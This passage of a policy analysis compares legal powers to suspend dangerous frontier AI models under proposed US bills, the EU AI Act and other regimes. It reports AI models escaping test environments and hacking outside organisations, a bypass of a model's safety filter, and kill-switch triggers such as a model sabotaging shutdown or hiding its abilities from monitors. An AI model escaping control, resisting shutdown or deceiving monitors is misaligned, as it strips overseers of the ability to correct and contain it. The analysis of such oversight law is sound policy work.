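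| Friday, April 27 | The Secretary issues a final order | The order lapses on July 26 unless renewed |
| Monday, April 30 | The developer sues in federal court in Washington | A court schedule by May 10, but no deadline for a ruling |
| Wednesday, July 25 | The Secretary renews the order on a new finding | Another new finding within 90 days |

The developer reaches a court 41 days after it has to stop its model. If the model earned $20 billion a year, the developer would lose more than $2 billion in sales before a judge assessed the evidence.

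The developer could get its model back much sooner by fixing the problem. The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets its conditions or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. In the example, a developer whose repair had worked could have had its model back online by April 9. The order must state the conditions from the start, along with any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic had neither stated conditions nor a specified repair in June, when officials were giving reporters several different reasons for the shutdown.

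The hearing is not fully independent, because the Secretary either decides the case or chooses the officer who conducts it. In mining, the commission that reviews orders is separate from the department that employs the inspector. But the Secretary must prove that adequate evidence supports the order and show the developer all the information behind it.

The bill makes no exception for classified information in these hearings. If an intelligence agency knew that a group was already using the bypass, the Secretary would have to reveal that to the developer or leave it out of the case. Courts let lawyers with security clearances see secret evidence in such cases, and Congress could add a similar rule.

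A court can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgement under this standard, so the agency hearing may be the developer's best chance to dispute the science.

The Secretary can also avoid court altogether, because a judge can review a provisional order only after a final order follows it. If the Secretary lifts the provisional order on day 40 or lets it lapse, the developer never gets to argue in court that the evidence was too weak. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under section 8 they could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence. The Secretary can't do this indefinitely, because a second provisional order requires materially different facts.

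Waiting 45 days for a judge seems too long when both sides get into court within about five days under workplace law. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but require a judge to confirm it within, say, ten days. The judge would need to decide only whether there was credible evidence of an imminent danger, leaving the full argument for later. If the danger were real, Commerce should be able to produce that evidence in ten days. If it weren't, keeping the order in place for several more weeks would cost the developer a great deal.

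### What the order could cover

An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. The Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or ban the model only while a named safeguard was missing. For the nerve agent model, the order might block chemistry questions from unverified users until the developer had repaired the filter. A hospital could keep using the model to summarise patient notes.

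Besides taking a model off the market, an emergency order under Section 8 could restrict the developer's internal use and further development of it. Section 8 applies to developers in all three tiers, so a company too small to need an IVO could still receive an order, though nobody would have had a duty to warn the Secretary about its model.

Unless the order makes an exception, it also covers two kinds of related model:

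- Modified models, which the developer makes by changing the weights of the suspended one, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model.
- Derived models, which the developer starts building after the order arrives and trains in substantial part on the suspended model's weights, internal workings or answers.

Applying the order to modified versions stops a developer from making a small change and releasing the same model under a new name. But it also applies to genuine fixes, so a developer that retrained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents would have to wait for the Secretary's permission to release it. The Secretary could avoid this delay by exempting any version that passed a specified test.

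The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer could therefore be liable.

A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. One earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still profit from disobeying. Prison is more likely to deter its executives, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could get up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get a court injunction without showing that the violation would cause irreparable harm, which the government often has to prove.

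### Could officials still use export law?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause this way. A developer restricted in any other way could sue immediately, without the 45-day wait.

The clause might not have stopped the order of June 2026. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of Anthropic's models. That is a national security risk, but not necessarily an imminent catastrophic risk as the bill defines one. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, Commerce could have sent the same letter and argued that section 8 was irrelevant.

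Anthropic would have replied that the official reason was incomplete. The clause covers any action based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, and a White House adviser had publicly compared the bypass to a cyber weapon. If a judge had agreed, the export order would have been unenforceable. But Anthropic would have had to prove what officials were thinking, perhaps without seeing their internal messages.

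This leaves a strange incentive, because officials with good evidence of an imminent catastrophe would have to follow section 8, with its hearings and time limits, while officials with a vaguer worry could avoid both by using export law. The Center for American Progress's proposal to apply the same rules to every restriction, whatever law officials used, would remove most of this incentive.

If Lutnick had instead used section 8 in June, he would have needed to make a preliminary determination that Fable presented a risk of catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to support with the bypass that Amazon found, since weaker public models could produce the same results. Anthropic would normally have had a warning and a chance to fix the filter. The order could have covered hacking requests from everyone, including Americans, instead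 of all requests from foreigners. Congress would have had a copy by June 15. The public might have had to wait longer, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

The clause could also delay the response to a real emergency. For example, a model might be attacking hospital computers at 3 a.m., and officials at the Department of Homeland Security might be able to get its servers cut off. If they ordered this to prevent an imminent catastrophe, their order would be unenforceable, and they would have to reach the Commerce Secretary. FBI agents with a warrant might be able to seize the servers as evidence of a crime, but they shouldn't have to invent another reason to stop an attack. A short exception would solve this by letting another agency act for 24 hours while Commerce decided whether to issue its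 own order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to Homeland Security instead. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

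The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could slow a model down, cut off some users or shut it down, as long as the response was proportionate. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill doesn't ban early review.

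The main limitation is that the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". The qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or escaping control. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's text, officials who discovered a purely potential danger would have to wait until a qualifying incident occurred.

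| Case | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a bypass for the nerve agent model, and nobody has used it | Yes, if the danger is imminent | No | No, because the weapon is chemical |
| Amazon gets past Fable's filter | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's models escape and hack Hugging Face | Only if they present an imminent catastrophic risk | Probably | Only if a judge agrees that they present an imminent risk of that size |

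The bill probably covers the Hugging Face case, but this is uncertain because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were still part of a research exercise when they escaped. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be a test subject.

The two bills cover each other's weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but only if they can show that a very large disaster is close. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require a prediction, and a loss of control can justify an order even if it has done no damage. That seems reasonable for at least a temporary restriction, because a model that escapes once may well do so again.

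The Kill Switch Act also does more to protect customers. A developer under an order must notify its users where practicable, and the rules on shutdown equipment must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. One option is to move important services to a backup system or an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act has no provisions for users, and only the developer has a right to the administrative hearing. A hospital that relied on a suspended model would therefore depend on the developer or the Secretary to consider its needs.

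If Congress passed both bills as introduced, they might conflict. Section 8 would override any other power to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk unless the law granting that power specifically mentioned section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. Homeland Security could argue that its order responded to a past incident, but most shutdowns after an incident are meant to prevent another. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence to either bill to specify which department has priority.

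### The SAFE AI Act and corrective orders

Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. In her office's announcement, Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" and might exclude a danger that will take months to cause harm, even if officials have only days to prevent it. The outline also promises developers due process and would let states adopt stronger protections.

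*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the plan had become a discussion draft by December 4, and compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a separate Senate draft that would let the government block models but would also override state laws.

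Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Trahan's November revisions add corrective orders, which would require a developer to fix a problem. These are useful because the July bill has little between a recommendation and an emergency order. A developer has to say how it will respond to its IVO's advice, but if the response is inadequate and the danger isn't imminent, the Secretary can't use section 8. For example, an IVO might find that a developer's servers were so poorly protected that a thief could probably copy the weights within a year. Shutting down the model would be excessive, but the developer should have to improve its security.

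A corrective order might also have been enough in June. Officials wanted a better filter, and Anthropic had one within about three weeks. An order to produce the filter by July 1, and to monitor hacking requests more closely until then, would have let nearly all of Fable's users keep using the model.

The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on corrective orders. After the first crash, the FAA issued instructions to pilots, which were in effect a corrective order, and kept the planes flying while it waited for a software fix. Mine law partly addresses this risk by setting a deadline for repairs. If an operator misses it, the inspector can order miners out without proving that the danger is imminent. Trahan could use the same rule for AI, so that a developer that missed the deadline in a corrective order would face a suspension of the affected uses. The full text of her revisions will need to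 specify when officials can issue these orders and what happens to developers that ignore them.

### Could the Commerce Department use the power well?

Almost everything in July's bill depends on the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules, license IVOs, read incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The bill provides no money for emergency work. It lets the department charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public register.

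The June draft would have written CAISI into law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the July bill doesn't mention it. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order, but not CAISI, which tests models for the government. This omission is strange because the June dispute was largely about whether Fable's safeguards worked. Without CAISI's advice, the department would have to rely on the IVO or guess.

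A small emergency team wouldn't cost much. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. Commerce would need about 15 people to keep one specialist on duty for each of three areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. At $400,000 each, including equipment and overheads, they would cost about $6 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion a mistaken suspension might cost. Hiring them would be harder, since frontier developers want the same people and can pay far more than the government.

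A bigger weakness is that the bill gives Commerce no power to subpoena documents or question staff. The Under Secretary could see an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting evidence, and could order a new assessment of a very large developer. But if a whistleblower reported a danger at a company without an IVO, officials would have to ask the company for its logs, and the company could refuse. Mine inspectors, by comparison, can enter without a warrant and must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year.

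The Secretary could be unable to justify an order because the evidence needed may be inside the company. The Kill Switch Act deals with this better, since it would let Homeland Security subpoena documents, require testimony, investigate abroad, and use on-site inspections or technical audits to check that a developer had obeyed. The FRONTIER Act has no such check. Congress should add those powers to whichever bill it passes, along with a right to test a model within a day or two when there is credible evidence of danger. Testing for two days is much less disruptive than a suspension, so it should require less evidence.

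Independence is the hardest problem. The Secretary is a political appointee whose job includes promoting American exports, including AI. Congress has separated jobs like these before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety work. In 1996, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's formal mission.

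Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump on March 12, 2019, to assure him that the 737 MAX was safe. The call didn't prevent the grounding, which Trump announced himself the next day. But a developer on good terms with the White House might persuade the Secretary to ignore a referral, while one that had quarrelled with the administration might receive an order based on weak evidence. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce acted against its models.

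The Under Secretary would find it hard to resist either kind of pressure. The Secretary chooses the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and can overrule the Under Secretary's advice. The advice does not have to be in writing, so Congress might never learn that the department's expert had objected.

Congress could improve this without creating a new agency. It could require the Under Secretary and CAISI to write down their views before each order, or as soon as possible afterwards in an emergency, and send them to the committees that receive the order. It could have an officer from outside the department conduct the hearing. It could also borrow the rule from workplace law, so that if the Secretary arbitrarily ignored an IVO's referral, a state attorney general who had received the referral could ask a judge to make the Secretary respond. The judge would decide only whether the Secretary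 had seriously considered the warning, not whether to suspend the model.

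## What can the European Union and other governments order?

The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026, but by early December it had publicly used only the mildest, asking companies for information. China can suspend a public AI service, and South Korea can order a developer to stop or correct a violation. The United Kingdom has only general emergency powers. None of these governments' AI laws requires a private evaluator to warn the government about a dangerous model.

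### From an alert to a recall

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

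*Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, published online by the European Commission, cover the steps from a first suspicion to a recall.

| Article | Step | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents or information | The Commission needs them to assess whether the developer is complying |
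| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model, after consulting a board of member states | The information was not enough to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; to require risk reduction, an evaluation must also have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |

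The Commission can start this process without an alert. Before most of these steps, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.

Read literally, Article 93 makes it harder for the Commission to order a better filter than to recall the model, because only an order for a filter depends on an evaluation. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to examine a model before recalling it and to explain why a filter wouldn't have been enough.

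The word "request" is also misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, equal to 60 days of the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine. But Article 101 has no prison terms. It mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally means daily fines, without specifying when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. A developer might pay the fine and keep selling the model until the Commission brought a second case.

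The Commission's right to inspect is stronger. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand the model weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the Commission's testers were doing. The Commission can use these powers before it opens a formal case. METR has similar access at Anthropic only by agreement, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department no comparable power.

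### An emergency order with a doubtful basis

The same regulation gives the Commission a power close to an emergency order. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order "interim measures", including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the AI Act.

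Suppose the developer of the nerve agent model from the earlier example also sells it in Europe, and leaves the posted bypass open for three weeks. The Commission could argue that the developer had broken its duty to reduce systemic risks, and that waiting for a full investigation would be dangerous. It wouldn't have to show that an attack was imminent. But it couldn't use this power if the developer had done everything the Act required, no matter how dangerous the model was.

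It is doubtful whether the power to order interim measures would survive a court challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither clause mentions interim measures, and the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the Act doesn't grant. It could argue that an interim order only brings forward the withdrawal it can already request under Article 93, but a request differs from an order. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the acts that lead to a fine.

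Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the regulation also sets no time limit on these measures. EU lawmakers could settle these issues by writing the power to impose such measures into the AI Act itself, with a time limit and a penalty.

### What the developer can do about it

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings. Where these contain another company's secrets, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions, provided they don't show them to the developer.

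A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers facing a restriction or recall the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Article 18 requires officials to state their exact grounds and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an urgent case they can act immediately, but must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

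The developer can also challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts without waiting for a later decision. A lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision automatically, but the developer can ask a judge to suspend it. This is fairer than the long wait for a court under the FRONTIER Act.

### What the Commission has done since August

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The amendments also delayed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that they did not change the August 2 start date for the Commission's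 enforcement powers. For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This exception matters less over time as developers replace their older models.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

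The more serious cases are OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and a similar one in which an Anthropic model broke out of a test environment and gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

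*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It has not announced an alert from the panel, a compulsory evaluation or a request to withdraw a model. But in September another spokesperson had reminded developers that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

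These investigations will test how much of a developer's work the Act covers. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption may protect both companies. The Commission could answer that a model attacking a real company is in real-world conditions, but neither developer had meant to test its model in those conditions. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. That argument seems stronger if the company was already selling the same model or a closely related one.

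Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A team of 36 could probably examine one or two models thoroughly at a time. The Commission can hire outside experts, but an emergency would still take staff away from their other work.

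### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. They also send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, attaching the evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office therefore usually gets an evaluator's findings from the developer.

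After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those in most of the contracts described earlier. But an evaluator that finds a way to get a nerve agent recipe out of a model shouldn't publish that method, and the Code doesn't require evaluators to warn the AI Office privately.

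The Code requires the developer to report serious incidents, with a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in the incident. As in California, a posted method for bypassing a model's safeguards would not count as a serious incident if nobody had used it.

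Developers may also disagree with officials about what they have to report. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, although the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking it.

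### Can an evaluator go to the AI Office anyway?

An evaluator can warn the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the tool is open to contractors as well as employees and accepts anonymous reports. Anonymity won't help much if only six outsiders work at the company, because the company could easily narrow down who made the report.

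The legal protection is more useful. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers people who work for contractors. It also protects the firm a whistleblower works for, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. This gives an auditing firm in Europe some protection against losing its client. SB 53 doesn't offer that protection, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. A confidentiality agreement can't remove the rights the directive grants.

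The report must concern a breach of the law that has happened or is very likely to happen. This requirement is a smaller obstacle than in the United States, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach of the AI Act. An auditor who thinks a developer's safeguards are too weak can usually describe that as a breach. It is less clear whether the directive would help a METR employee in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law. A European court might well protect that person, but the developer would probably sue in California.

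### The scientific panel compared with a private auditor

The scientific panel has 60 members, mostly academics, who serve two years at a time. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 must agree.

| | EU scientific panel | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The Commission | The developer |
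| Information | Its own research, and whatever the Commission requests on its behalf | Continuous monitoring of the developer |
| Test for a warning | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | A determination that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Must it warn? | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Must the government act? | No | No |

The panel's test is much better suited to a warning, because it requires only a suspicion, not a prediction about timing. Its members also don't lose a client if they send one. But the panel has no staff inside the developers, so it may have little reason for suspicion until an incident becomes public. It met on October 9 to discuss models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. That was months after the incidents. An IVO might have noticed the weak test environment beforehand.

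Some members can also find out through their outside work. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel, and Apollo has people working inside OpenAI. If those people found something alarming, Hobbhahn might be free to vote for an alert but not to tell the other 59 members why. The panel's rules require members to declare their interests and protect confidential information, but the rules can't release Apollo from its contract with OpenAI.

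When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it disadvantages the few organisations that already know the model well.

The EU could combine the strengths of both systems by requiring the outside evaluators that developers hire under the Code to tell the AI Office when they have reason to suspect a serious systemic risk. The AI Office already has a secure channel for the panel's alerts. It could use its right to demand access to check a warning without relying on the evaluator's evidence, but it would need more than 36 people to do this quickly.

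### China requires filing before release

China comes closest to having a veto over public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That covers almost every general-purpose chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, expects developers to complete the filing before launch.

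If a service breaks the rules, officials can order the developer to fix the problem, and they can suspend the service if the developer refuses or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Unlike the US Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, they don't have to show that a catastrophe is close.

China's assessment mostly concerns content. A 2024 technical document listed 31 risks to test for, including subversion, separatism, discrimination and copyright infringement. It required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. That may be reasonable for offensive jokes, but a model could pass while answering one in twenty requests for help with a nerve agent. China's power to hold back a model is therefore much stronger than the test it has published for using that power.

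The developer can assess its own service or hire a third party, but the developer submits the results in either case. The 2023 measures don't require the third party to report a danger separately.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand documents, investigate suspected violations and order a developer to stop or correct them.

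The ministry can issue the order only if there is a violation, so it couldn't use it against a dangerous model whose developer had followed the rules. The fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about half a minute. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine gives such a developer almost no reason to obey, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or its other business in the country.

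The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading models under agreements with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access or stop a release, so if it finds a danger, it can only tell the developer and ministers.

As a last resort, UK ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened, is happening or is "about to occur". The regulations can ban specified activities, which could presumably include running a particular model. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws might not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.

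The Act was written for disasters such as floods and terrorist attacks, and the government didn't use this part of it even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers would probably hesitate to invoke it over a test result, especially if the developer insisted that its filter worked. If they were convinced of the danger, they could ban the model in Britain within hours, but they have no equivalent power to make the developer hand over the evidence they might need to decide.

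## What limits does the US Constitution set?

The Constitution would probably allow Congress to let an official suspend a dangerous AI model first and hold a hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act is most vulnerable to constitutional challenge where it makes a developer wait up to 45 days before a court can consider most objections to a provisional order. A president acting without a statute could do much less. No court has yet decided whether the government may order a developer to suspend a model, so these conclusions rest on older cases about films, coal mines and encryption.

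### Is any part of a model speech?

The First Amendment would restrict such an order only if some part of the model counted as speech. The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program's source code, the version people can read. An appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. That ruling isn't a precedent, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. But another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech. It added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government can regulate it.

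Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train and run a model, but not its weights. People don't use the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to explain ideas to each other. The weights instruct a machine, much like object code, which the *Bernstein* ruling did not cover. A developer could answer that a medium can store expression even if people can't read it directly, as a vinyl record stores a song.

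The First Amendment case for protecting the model's answers is stronger. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the American readers' rights, not the foreign senders'. Someone who uses a model to learn chemistry could likewise claim a right to receive its answers, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect answers as an extension of the user's speech. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, wrote that she was not yet prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's words as speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

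Even if a model's answers are speech, a recipe for a nerve agent may get little protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, whereas a developer that installed a filter was trying not to help them.

### Would a suspension be a prior restraint?

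A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that such orders are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print secret documents about the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. An order blocking release of the nerve agent model from the earlier example would not meet that standard if the chance of an attack was about 0.2% a year, no matter how many people an attack might kill.

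The government has once won a court order blocking publication of information about a weapon. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

The government would do better to argue that it is regulating what a product does, regardless of what the product says. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld rules on software for this reason. One judge, for example, refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that could have shut down an app with 170 million American users, because Congress had good reason to worry about China's access to their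 data. However, that law gave TikTok's owner 270 days to sell the app, whereas section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets one official act immediately.

Under this argument, a narrow order could be harder to defend than a broad one. An order that blocked only chemistry answers would single out a subject, and courts normally apply their strictest test to such rules. The government must show that the restriction is closely fitted to a compelling need. A complete suspension treats all subjects alike, so it might face an easier test even though it cuts off far more speech. Judges should resist that result, and they have a precedent for upholding the narrow order. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

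If a court treated the order as a restraint on speech, it might demand the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland law that required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board and to sue if they wanted to show a film the board had banned.

| | *Freedman* | Provisional order under section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must go to court? | The censor | The developer |
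| How long can the restraint last before a judge considers it? | A brief, fixed period | Up to 45 days, or longer if the developer is slow to sue over a final order |
| How soon must the judge rule? | Promptly | As fast as possible, with no fixed deadline |
| Who must prove the case? | The censor | The Secretary at the agency hearing; in court, the developer must show that the final order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |

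Section 8 would probably fail this test. When customs officers seized allegedly obscene pictures in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court allowed the government 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards if it applies regardless of the content of speech. No court has decided which rule applies to a model. If a judge had to confirm each use of the power within ten days, as suggested earlier, the power would have a good chance of surviving under either rule.

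### Can the government force developers and auditors to report?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts judge such requirements under three standards, as Lawfare explains in an article on a lawsuit by the developer xAI. The most lenient standard lets the government require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product, while the strictest invalidates most requirements.

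xAI had challenged a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The judge refused to suspend the law. In the passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the information was probably commercial speech, because it would help customers choose between models. But he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", and the company has appealed. A July brief, summarised on the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, defends the law as a way to break developers' monopoly on information about their systems.

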